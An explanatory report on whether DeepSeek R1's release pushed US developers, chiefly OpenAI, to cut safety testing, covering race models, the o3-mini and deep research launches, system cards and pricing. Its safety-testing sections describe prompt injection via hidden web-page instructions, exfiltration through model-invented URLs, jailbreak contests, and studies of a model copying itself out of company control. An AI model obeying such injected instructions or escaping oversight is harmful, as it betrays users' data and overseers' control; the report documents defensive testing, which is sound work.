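# How the AI industry responded to DeepSeek R1, and whether safety suffered

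## What DeepSeek R1 was and how its release can test for safety erosion

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It came close to the best American models of the time on published tests, but it cost far less to use, and anyone could download it. One week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day.

The release also bears on whether competition makes AI developers less careful. People who study AI risk have long worried that a company with a rival close behind it will launch sooner, test less or drop protections it would otherwise have kept. Competitive safety erosion means that a developer weakens its safety practices because a rival's progress makes keeping them a greater competitive disadvantage. If this worry is right, a strong and cheap new competitor should have caused some erosion among US developers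 in 2025, and opponents of AI rules should have cited R1 as a reason to do without them. Because R1 came from outside the US industry on a known date, the months around its release are a reasonable place to look for these effects.

### A cheap reasoning model with open weights

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI to make trading decisions, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. In December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek made R1 by training the same base model further to turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers. Researchers call that text the chain of thought. R1 showed its chain of thought to users, while OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model until then, hid it.

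*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the added training, which is a simple loop. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, usually in mathematics or coding, and writes 16 attempts at it. A program marks each attempt by comparing the final number with a reference answer or by running the code against tests. The training algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This loop alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate, raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek created R1 by adding training on cleaned-up examples and a last stage that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

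DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. It used the permissive MIT licence, as Yasir Atalan notes in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. DeepSeek also published its training recipe and six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Competitors could therefore study R1 in ways they could not study o1.

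How close was it? Guo and colleagues compare R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
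| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 are level on mathematics and programming contests. o1 leads on science questions and code editing, and by a large margin on factual knowledge. DeepSeek measured R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. User votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, provide some independent evidence that the two are close. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model after the site corrected for length and formatting.

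Price set R1 apart more than capability did. According to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), DeepSeek charged software developers $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or a piece of one. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, the early version of o1. Reading and writing a million tokens each would have cost $2.74 with R1 and $75 with o1-preview, about 27 times as much. R1 was also cheaper than models that did no extended reasoning, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o ($2.50 and $10) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3 and $15). DeepSeek could not have raised its price much, because the weights were public and any company could serve the same model for the cost of renting suitable chips.

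### What the reported training costs leave out

Two cost figures circulate for R1, and people often take one or the other for the price of the whole project. Neither is.

The larger figure, $5.576 million, is for V3 and comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, which Mok quotes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a slowed-down version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It used 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rent of $2 per hour. The figure covers V3's final training run, including the stages after the base model was complete. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which DeepSeek tested designs and data. Because it counts only chip rent, it also leaves out salaries and hardware purchases. Mok puts the cost of the 10,000 older A100 chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned at close to $80 million, about fourteen times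 the V3 figure. Gregory Allen of CSIS thought total training costs could be "much higher" than the disclosed amount, and unnamed experts told Reuters that the chips behind DeepSeek's earlier development might have cost over $1 billion. These are outside guesses, and Mok found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's figure as a measure of the final training run's cost.

The smaller figure, about $294,000, covers the step from the V3 base model to R1. Guo and colleagues break it down into 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 an hour. Their breakdown does not include earlier trials of the method on a smaller model, which used A100 chips. The two figures add up to roughly $5.9 million for the final runs that led to R1.

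That is still very little. Taboga compares DeepSeek's numbers with estimates from Stanford's AI Index of the computing cost of other training runs: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This comparison is fairer than the common one with the budgets of American data centres, which serve users for years after training ends. Taboga adds that DeepSeek's claims were mostly self-reported and that later analyses cast doubt on them.

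For a study of how other companies reacted, the true cost matters less than what executives believed in late January 2025. By then, the belief that a frontier model could cost under $6 million was already widespread. The $294,000 figure appeared later, so it cannot have influenced them at the time.

### What investors reacted to

Share prices hardly moved when R1 came out, but they fell between 24 and 27 January, after the first adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. According to Taboga, Nvidia fell by 17.0% over that period, an index of semiconductor companies by 9.1%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 by 3.0% and the S&P 500 by 1.5%. Mok reports that Nvidia regained about 9% the next day.

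The crash is weak evidence that R1 put American AI developers under severe pressure. Investors sold the companies that supply computing power, on the theory that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. Over the same window, Meta gained 1.9%, Amazon gained 0.2%, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, lost only 2.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so share prices don't directly measure how investors rated their prospects. Taboga also warns that the window fell in an earnings season and that its limits are somewhat arbitrary, and he treats the returns as a description, not an estimate of what R1 caused.

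Consumer demand is probably a better sign of the pressure on developers. By the end of January, DeepSeek's app was the top free app in Apple's App Store in the United States and 51 other countries, according to Mok. This was ordinary competition for OpenAI, which sold both a reasoning model and the most popular chatbot.

### Why a closer rival might lower safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the worry about racing. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability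 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is large, skill matters more relative to cutting corners, because teams usually differ so much in capability that dropping precautions gains little.

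For every team, a small cut in safety raises both the chance of winning and the chance that its victory ends badly. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and suppose that the leader's capability is 1.6 and the follower's 1.2.

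- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, both choose safety μ/(*en*), with a ceiling of 1. Here that comes to 2/2 = 1. The leader wins with full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1), which is 2. The leader takes safety 0.8 and the follower 0.6. The leader wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% risk of disaster.
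- If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams counts. The leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, so 0.4. At that level its score is 1.2, which the follower could match only by dropping every precaution it has. The risk is 60%.

If the follower improves from 1.2 to 1.5, a leader that knows only its own capability does nothing, because it cannot see the change, and the risk stays at 20%. A leader that can see the change learns that its gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. It lowers its safety to 0.1 as well, and the risk rises to 90%. R1's release was roughly this kind of event, since DeepSeek was a follower that moved closer to the leaders and published the evidence.

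Averaged over the capabilities the two teams might draw, the risk of disaster is zero with no information, one in three when each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve when all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about one another's capabilities and their own. They qualify this in the body of the paper. Having no information is always safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. For example, with two teams and both values at 0.5, the formulas give risks of 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Extra competitors raise the risk when capabilities are public or unknown to everyone, but can lower it in some cases where each team knows only its own.

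If one accepts the model's set-up, the direction of its result carries over to 2025, but the sizes of the effects do not, since nobody can measure *e* or μ for OpenAI or Google. The model also has a single finish line and one winner, whereas AI companies release a new model every few months and share a market. A company that loses a month to safety testing therefore loses some customers rather than the whole race. The assumption most open to dispute is that safety is a single quantity and that more of it always slows development.

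### Why a closer rival might raise it

A contributor to *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected to the race model, arguing that development teams will need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. This is only one forum comment, but the events around R1 lend it some support. Taboga lists contractual trust among the assets that protect established companies when a comparable model becomes free to download. Mok reports that within days of R1's success, the administration of the US House of Representatives had told offices not to use DeepSeek for official work, and Italy's privacy regulator had opened an investigation. Microsoft, which offered R1 on its own cloud, advertised that it had put the model through "rigorous red teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. DeepSeek's own assessment rated the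 bare model's safety as only moderate. A developer in OpenAI's or Anthropic's position could have decided that its safeguards were now a selling point, in which case safety would add to a team's score in the race model.

However, buyers can reward only the safeguards they can see. A bank can check where a supplier stores its data and notice when a chatbot produces something offensive. It cannot tell whether the developer spent two weeks or eight testing whether a new model helps people make biological weapons, and it would have little commercial reason to pay for the longer test. Both forces could well operate at once, on different safeguards. If so, the visible protections should have held up after R1, and any erosion should appear in safeguards customers do not see, such as the length of testing before a launch. This is conjecture, but it suggests examining those less visible safeguards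 most closely.

### What a natural experiment needs

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare behaviour before and after it, or between parties more and less exposed to it. Suppose one state raises its minimum wage and the state next door does not. Researchers can use the neighbour to estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened without the rise, because the same recession or hot summer affects employers in both states. The comparison works only if no other change affects just one state at the same time and employers did not adjust in advance.

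DeepSeek released R1 to the whole world on the same day, so every US developer of advanced models faced it and none can serve as a control group. A before-and-after comparison for one company therefore includes the effects of everything else that happened to that company in the same months. Exposure did vary somewhat. OpenAI sold the product that R1 matched, while a company that made most of its money from advertising or cloud services had less to lose. If the more exposed companies changed their practices and the others did not, that would be only suggestive evidence of R1's influence, because there are so few companies and they differ in many other ways.

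The release date is also an imprecise cutoff. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 before the full release. By DeepSeek's own account, the preview already beat o1-preview on the AIME, by 52.5% to 44.6%. V3 followed in December. A rival watching the field closely could have begun to respond before 20 January, while most investors and politicians seem to have noticed only in the last week of the month.

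Then there are the confounders, other events or trends of the period that could explain a change which someone attributes to R1:

- In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Launches of models from that line in early 2025 may have been on their way whatever DeepSeek did.
- On 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI safety of October 2023. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. A company that became less forthcoming about its tests afterwards might simply have been responding to the change in Washington.
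- On 21 January 2025 the White House announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. A faster pace of building and spending had a cause of its own.
- In late January 2025, before the Lunar New Year, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they claimed could match or surpass o1 on key tests, as CSIS notes. A genuine reaction to Chinese competition need not have been a reaction to R1.
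- Throughout the period US companies competed with one another. Google's experimental model stood level with o1 and R1 on Chatbot Arena in the same week, so OpenAI would have had a close rival even if DeepSeek had never existed.

The most serious of these problems seems to be the rivalry between OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which began before R1, continued after its release, and creates the same pressure. A company that cut its testing for competitive reasons in March 2025 might have been responding to Google rather than DeepSeek.

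### Four questions for each case

Statistics cannot separate R1's effect from all this, but researchers sometimes can by using documents to answer the same four questions about each possible response.

1. What changed? The answer should be a public act with a date, such as a launch, a new price or a sentence that a company removed from its safety policy. General impressions that the mood had shifted will not do.
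2. Was it already planned? An announcement from before 20 January 2025 rules R1 out as the origin of a decision, though R1 may still have altered its timing or its form.
3. What ties it to R1? Closeness in time is the weakest link. A product that copies a feature of R1 is better evidence, and better still is a statement by someone who took part in the decision. Even such statements need some suspicion, since a company that wants lighter regulation or more public support has every reason to mention a Chinese threat.
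4. Did a safeguard weaken? A safeguard is a measure that reduces the harm a model can do. Filters against misuse, limits on who has access and a required test before release are all examples. Lower prices and earlier launches do not count by themselves. An earlier launch counts if the developer skipped or shortened a test to achieve it.

A case counts as competitive safety erosion caused by R1 only if it passes both the third and fourth questions. A price cut that DeepSeek clearly provoked shows that a company responded to the competition by lowering its prices. A weaker safety rule with no visible link to DeepSeek is a reason for concern about safety, but not evidence about R1. Prices and launches are public, while hours of testing mostly are not, so a lack of evidence for erosion is weaker support for "no effect" than it might appear.

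That shortage of data may be why some very precise numbers have spread. Longterm Wiki's *AI Development Racing Dynamics* credits the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with an estimate that competition has shortened safety evaluations at major AI companies by 40–60% since 2023, but gives no method. A table on the same page lists larger cuts, from 68% for "alignment testing" to 80% for external review, and cites only an "analysis of public safety reports from major AI labs", without naming any reports. The page also gives a 340% rise in turnover among safety evaluation staff, with no source. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* repeats the 40–60% figure in nearly the same words, but it appears to be a version of the same wiki, so it doesn't confirm the estimate.

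These percentages are not a usable baseline. Even if they were sound, they would not show R1's effect, because both pages date the shortening from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years before R1's release. A claim that testing got shorter needs to name the developer and the model, and to take its durations from the developer's own documents or from reporters who spoke to the testers.

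## OpenAI's launches of o3-mini and deep research

OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1. The model was a smaller, cheaper version of o3, the successor to o1. Within days OpenAI also launched deep research, an assistant that searches the web and writes reports. People who argue that R1 made American companies hurry cite the o3-mini launch more than any other. The order of events suggests a reaction to DeepSeek, but OpenAI had announced a schedule for o3-mini a month before R1 came out. Comparing the launch date with that schedule shows how much R1 could have changed the timing.

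### The schedule before R1

OpenAI presented o3 and o3-mini in a live stream on 20 December 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, closed by saying, "We plan to launch o3-mini around the end of January", with the full o3 to follow "shortly after that" (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). OpenAI also invited outside safety researchers to apply by 10 January for early access to the models.

On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini and wrote on X that OpenAI had "now finalized a version" and was "planning to ship in ~a couple of weeks" (post reproduced in Windows Central, 2025). Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) covered the post the next day and mentioned the earlier plan to launch at the end of January. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, two weeks after the post.

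o3-mini had been public knowledge for a month by 23 January, the date some press accounts give for its first announcement. That date would put the announcement after R1, but these accounts have mistaken a later post for the first one. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, written just before the launch, goes through Altman's posts in order. On 23 January he added that people using ChatGPT for free would get o3-mini too, a decision that R1 could have influenced.

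### How many days R1 could account for

On 28 January, the day after Nvidia's crash, Altman responded to DeepSeek in a public post. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) quotes him calling R1 "an impressive model" and promising that "we will pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. The post directly links OpenAI's release timing to R1, but it is vague. Altman did not name the releases, and he added that OpenAI was mostly excited to keep following its research roadmap. Customers and investors had just spent a week reading that DeepSeek had caught up, and a promise to hurry would have reassured them even if OpenAI did not change any release dates.

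According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), WIRED reported on the day of the launch, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had brought forward o3-mini's release date in response to R1. SiliconANGLE's summary doesn't give the original date or say how many days earlier the release was. *Reasoning in High Gear*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI maintained it had kept to its original schedule.

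Both accounts could be true. If OpenAI's internal target was 5 February, for example, that date would still count as "around the end of January", and launching on 31 January would be earlier than planned but within the announced schedule.

By the same reasoning, R1 could have brought o3-mini forward by seven days at most, and not at all if OpenAI had always planned to launch on 31 January. If "a couple of weeks" can mean as many as three, the last date that fits Altman's post of 17 January is 7 February. "Around the end of January" could hardly mean any later. BGR, in an article published just before the launch, also thought a release the following week would still fit OpenAI's plans.

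This limit assumes that OpenAI would have met its announced schedule without R1. AI companies often miss their own dates, and OpenAI did not release the full o3, promised for shortly after o3-mini, until April. R1 might therefore have prevented a delay rather than caused an early launch. Nobody can measure that effect without knowing how late OpenAI would otherwise have been. Still, the public evidence supports a shift of a few days, much less than "rushed out in response to DeepSeek" suggests.

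Other coverage adds little. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) connects the release to DeepSeek only by noting that it came afterward, and says OpenAI had previewed the model in December. It also quotes Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, telling CNBC the day before the launch, "Our mission is to make sure the U.S. wins this race". The remark shows how OpenAI wanted the public to see its work that week, but not when the company had planned to launch.

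According to SiliconANGLE's summary of WIRED's report, sources also said that OpenAI had built o1 on software not designed for commercial use and had given up some "experimental rigor" for speed. OpenAI first released o1 in September 2024, so if the sources are right, the company was already giving up some rigor for speed months before DeepSeek became a serious competitor. However, "experimental rigor" need not refer to safety testing.

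### What OpenAI had tested when R1 appeared

The main evidence on whether OpenAI gained a few days by cutting tests is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the one for o3-mini on launch day. In it, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes between a near-final version of the model and the launched version, which had received small improvements from further training. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, supply dates for one group of outside testers, from two Spanish universities. Together they give a partial calendar:

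| Test | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest to break the model's safeguards, run with the company Gray Swan | Near-final | Opened 4 January |
| Comparison of o3-mini with o1 and GPT-4o by outside red teamers | Near-final | Not given |
| Two persuasion tests with human judges | Near-final | Not given |
| OpenAI's other safety and dangerous-capability tests | Launched | Not given, with a final round before launch |
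| Automated test with 10,080 prompts by Arrieta and colleagues | Early beta | 21 to 29 January |

These dates do not prove that any of OpenAI's own tests was complete by 20 January. The tests of the near-final version probably were, since by 17 January OpenAI had settled on a final version and Altman was thanking testers in the past tense. The timing of the other tests is less clear. If OpenAI launched the version that Altman called final on 17 January, it had fourteen days to test that version, and R1 was out for eleven of them, so an executive who wanted to cut tests because of DeepSeek would have had the chance.

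No published evidence shows that anyone shortened o3-mini's safety testing. On its launch page, OpenAI (2025) states that it assessed o3-mini with the same approach as o1. The system card reports the same broad types of test as for o1, including some that take time. Seven biologists spent a week answering questions about biological threats with the help of a version that had no safety training, and ten experts on nuclear and radiological weapons held 123 conversations with such a version. The card shows that these tests took place, but only OpenAI's staff would know whether the company had meant to spend longer on them.

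The results do not suggest weakened safeguards either. Red teamers found o3-mini about as safe as o1, and preferred it to GPT-4o on safety in 73% of their own comparisons. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini, compared with 3.7% for o1-mini, 4.0% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for the larger o1. The comparison with o1-mini is the most relevant because o3-mini replaced it in ChatGPT.

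OpenAI also had to apply its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it may release. Under the version then in force, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards. OpenAI rated o3-mini low for cybersecurity and medium for the rest. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium for autonomy, which covers the ability to do AI research and act without supervision. OpenAI responded, at least on paper, with additional measures such as live monitoring for influence operations and studies of how a future model might copy itself out of the company's control.

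The outside testing is more open to criticism. Arrieta and colleagues used a program to write provocative or harmful prompts, ran them through OpenAI's system, and checked by hand the answers that another model had flagged. They confirmed 87 unsafe answers to 10,080 prompts, but a filter had blocked 4,491 of the prompts (about 45%), apparently before they reached o3-mini. The testers did not know whether OpenAI would keep this filter after launch, and they recommended rerunning the blocked prompts if it was removed. They finished on 29 January, two days before the launch, which hardly left OpenAI enough time to rerun tests or retrain the model.

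In December, OpenAI had announced both the 10 January application deadline and the launch at the end of that month, so DeepSeek was not to blame for the tight schedule. A researcher who applied on the last day could expect little more than three weeks before the launch. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also described the programme as an addition to the company's formal tests, not a replacement. The episode suggests that OpenAI had decided before R1 to give outside researchers little time to influence a launch.

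### Deep research and its late system card

Deep research is a mode of ChatGPT that runs many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with links to its sources. It used an early version of the full o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. Around 2 February, OpenAI made deep research available to subscribers to Pro, its most expensive plan for individuals. OpenAI published the system card only on 25 February, when it widened access, so customers used its most capable system for about three weeks before outsiders had a detailed account of the risks.

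OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes two rounds of testing. The company says it carried out "rigorous safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews" before the Pro launch, with extra work on the dangers of web browsing. It says it did "further human probing and automated testing for select risks" between the two dates because the earlier tests had revealed ways to improve its methods. The introduction does not specify which risks.

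Some of OpenAI's work on browsing produced clear improvements. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page for the model to follow. In the worst of OpenAI's tests, which used images, the success rate of these attacks fell from 18.5% to 2.6% after OpenAI added protections. OpenAI also stopped deep research from opening web addresses that the model itself had made up, because a hijacked model could use them to send a user's data to an attacker. On a standard set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, deep research gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 99% for o1 and 89% for GPT-4o.

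OpenAI rated deep research medium in all four Preparedness categories. It was the company's first medium in cybersecurity, and the rating came mostly from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. These are the shares of exercises that each system solved when it had twelve attempts:

| Difficulty | o3-mini | Deep research, no web access | Deep research, with web access |
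|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 61% | 82% | 92% |
| University | 21% | 55% | 91% |
| Professional | 21% | 47% | 70% |

The last column overstates the model's skill because deep research sometimes found published solutions online. Once OpenAI removed those attempts, web access made no clear difference. The comparison without web access avoids this problem and still shows a large improvement over o3-mini.

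The biological results were more worrying. OpenAI wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. A model with that ability would have been rated high, and OpenAI's own rule would have blocked its release.

Critics complained that OpenAI had put such a system on sale without a safety report. The report was late, and the delay did harm even if every test took place on time. Biosecurity experts could not examine OpenAI's reasoning for the medium rating until paying customers had used the product for three weeks, and by then an objection could no longer affect the first launch.

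The second accusation, that OpenAI launched without the necessary tests, remains unproven. OpenAI needed a rating of medium or lower before the Pro launch, and it says it had completed Preparedness evaluations by then. But it wrote this after the launch and gives no date for the decision by its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the ratings, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

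OpenAI admits that it tested "select risks" further while Pro subscribers had access. Depending on the risk, this could be sensible caution before a wider release or a sign that the first launch came too soon. Limiting access to a small group reduces harms that grow with the number of users, such as biased answers or invented facts about people. It gives much less protection against misuse that takes only one determined person with a subscription. If the risks included biological weapons, OpenAI should have finished those tests before giving any customer access, though delaying tests for privacy or bias was easier to defend.

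### Whether R1 moved deep research forward

OpenAI launched deep research less than a week after Altman promised to "pull up some releases." It may have been one of the releases he meant, but he did not name it, and WIRED's claim, as relayed by SiliconANGLE, is only about o3-mini. Deep research also had no earlier public target date. According to Willison's notes, Altman gave approximate dates in December for o3-mini and the full o3 but did not mention deep research. It is therefore impossible to calculate how far the deep research launch could have been moved up, whereas for o3-mini the limit is about a week.

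R1 is very unlikely to have prompted OpenAI to build deep research. OpenAI created new datasets of browsing tasks, trained the model on them and recruited outside red teamers, which would be very hard to do in the thirteen days after R1's release on 20 January. R1 could have changed the launch date, and perhaps the decision to launch before the system card was ready. The late card would fit that explanation, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had found web browsing harder to test than it expected, as its account of solutions leaking into its hacking exercises suggests. OpenAI had, after all, published o3-mini's card on time only days earlier, when DeepSeek was getting at least as much attention.

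Google had been selling a research assistant, also called Deep Research, since December 2024. It competed more directly with OpenAI's deep research than R1 did, because R1 was a model and not a tool for writing reports from the web. If a rival did make OpenAI launch deep research early, Google is at least as plausible a cause as DeepSeek.

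## Price cuts, free access and visible reasoning

R1 was cheap, its chat version was free, and it showed its reasoning. OpenAI changed its products in all three respects within three weeks of R1's release. The link between these changes and DeepSeek is well documented for the display of reasoning, plausible for free access and weak for prices.

### What US companies charged

Software developers pay by the token to use a model through an API, which connects their program to the company's servers. The table gives American prices in dollars per million tokens. The prices for o1, o1-mini and o3-mini come from *Reasoning in High Gear*, the other January prices from Taboga, and the later ones from Willison (2025).

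| Company | Model | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | January 2025 | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | January 2025 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 1.10 | 4.40 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Until 10 June 2025 | 10.00 | 40.00 |
| OpenAI | o3 | From 10 June 2025 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | January and June 2025 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
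| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | June 2025 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | June 2025 | 15.00 | 75.00 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompts under 200,000 tokens) | June 2025 | 1.25 | 10.00 |

o3-mini cost 63% less than o1-mini, the model it replaced, and 93% less than o1, as TestingCatalog's *o3-mini AI model now available to free-tier ChatGPT users* (2025) reported. It still cost twice as much as R1. OpenAI left the price of GPT-4o alone, although R1 undercut that model too.

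Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have answered DeepSeek with a general price cut. Anthropic charged the same for its mid-range Sonnet model in June as in January. Google's price for its Pro models rose from $2.19 per million tokens for the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to $3.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both figures are averages of input and output prices that count three input tokens for every output token, a method used by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The newer models were better, so customers still got more for their money.

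OpenAI, the company most exposed to R1, cut its prices the most. This is what we would expect if R1 influenced pricing, but OpenAI's reasoning models were also very expensive to begin with, so it had a lot of room to cut.

### The price to expect without R1

The price of a given level of capability had been falling steeply for years. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a DeepLearning.AI article published before R1, described fierce competition and listed an earlier DeepSeek model at $0.14 and $0.28 per million tokens, compared with $30 and $60 for the original GPT-4.

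Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given test score fell. For each score, it selected the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time. For example, reaching GPT-4's score on graduate-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, and the fitted price fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across six tests and a range of scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, with a median of 50. When Epoch AI used only data from 2024 onward, the median rose to 200.

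These rates give a rough estimate of what o3-mini would have cost without R1. OpenAI launched it 141 days, or 0.386 years, after o1-mini, which came out on 12 September 2024. At the median rate of 50-fold a year, prices should fall over that time by a factor of 50^0.386, or 4.53. o1-mini cost $5.25 on the three-to-one measure, so the trend predicts a price of $5.25 ÷ 4.53 = $1.16 for o3-mini. OpenAI charged $1.93. On this calculation, o3-mini cost more than the trend predicts, so R1 isn't needed to explain its price.

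The result depends on the starting model. OpenAI claimed that o3-mini on its medium setting matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science, so one could start instead from o1-preview, which came out on the same day as o1-mini and cost five times as much:

| Assumed yearly fall | Expected price, from o1-mini ($5.25) | Expected price, from o1-preview ($26.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23 times | $3.34 | $16.69 |
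| 9 times | $2.25 | $11.23 |
| 50 times | $1.16 | $5.79 |
| 200 times | $0.68 | $3.39 |
| Actual price of o3-mini | $1.93 | $1.93 |

The slowest rate in the table is an estimate for the cost of solving AIME 2024 problems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites it from earlier work, along with a much faster estimate of 24.5 times a year for MATH-500.

For competition mathematics, o1-mini is the better starting point for the price comparison, because it already beat o1-preview there and Epoch AI's method always tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score. On graduate-level science, o1-preview was stronger than o1-mini, and o3-mini was unusually cheap, at a third of the price the median trend predicts. R1 may have contributed to that low price, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a price for o3-mini before R1's release that would show whether it did.

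The calculation is rough for other reasons too. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its data because they write many more tokens per answer, so their price per token understates what they cost to use. It did include DeepSeek's V3, so the trend can serve as a baseline without R1 but still reflects DeepSeek's earlier pricing. Studies of cost per task, which account for differences in token use, also find steep declines. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Aider-Polyglot coding test halves every 1.0 to 2.4 months, depending on the statistical method.

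*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates a much slower decline, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. At the economy rate, o1-mini's successor would have cost $4.12. But Du tracks the price of a market tier, which falls more slowly than the price of a fixed capability because the models in the tier improve from year to year.

The trend explains less of the o3 price cut. OpenAI lowered the price by 80% after only 55 days on sale. If prices fell 50-fold a year, the input price would have dropped from $10 to about $5.50 in that time, but OpenAI cut it to $2. By June, however, R1 was no longer the obvious rival. On the three-to-one measure, o3 fell from $17.50 to $3.50, just above the $3.44 that Google charged for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* notes that Gemini had until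 then been much cheaper at similar performance.

LatestLY's *OpenAI o3 Model Price Reduced by 80%* (2025) quotes OpenAI's technical reason for the cut: "We optimized our inference stack that serves o3. Same exact model—just cheaper." Inference means running a trained model for its users. Competition from Google could still have forced OpenAI to lower the price, with better engineering allowing it to afford the cut.

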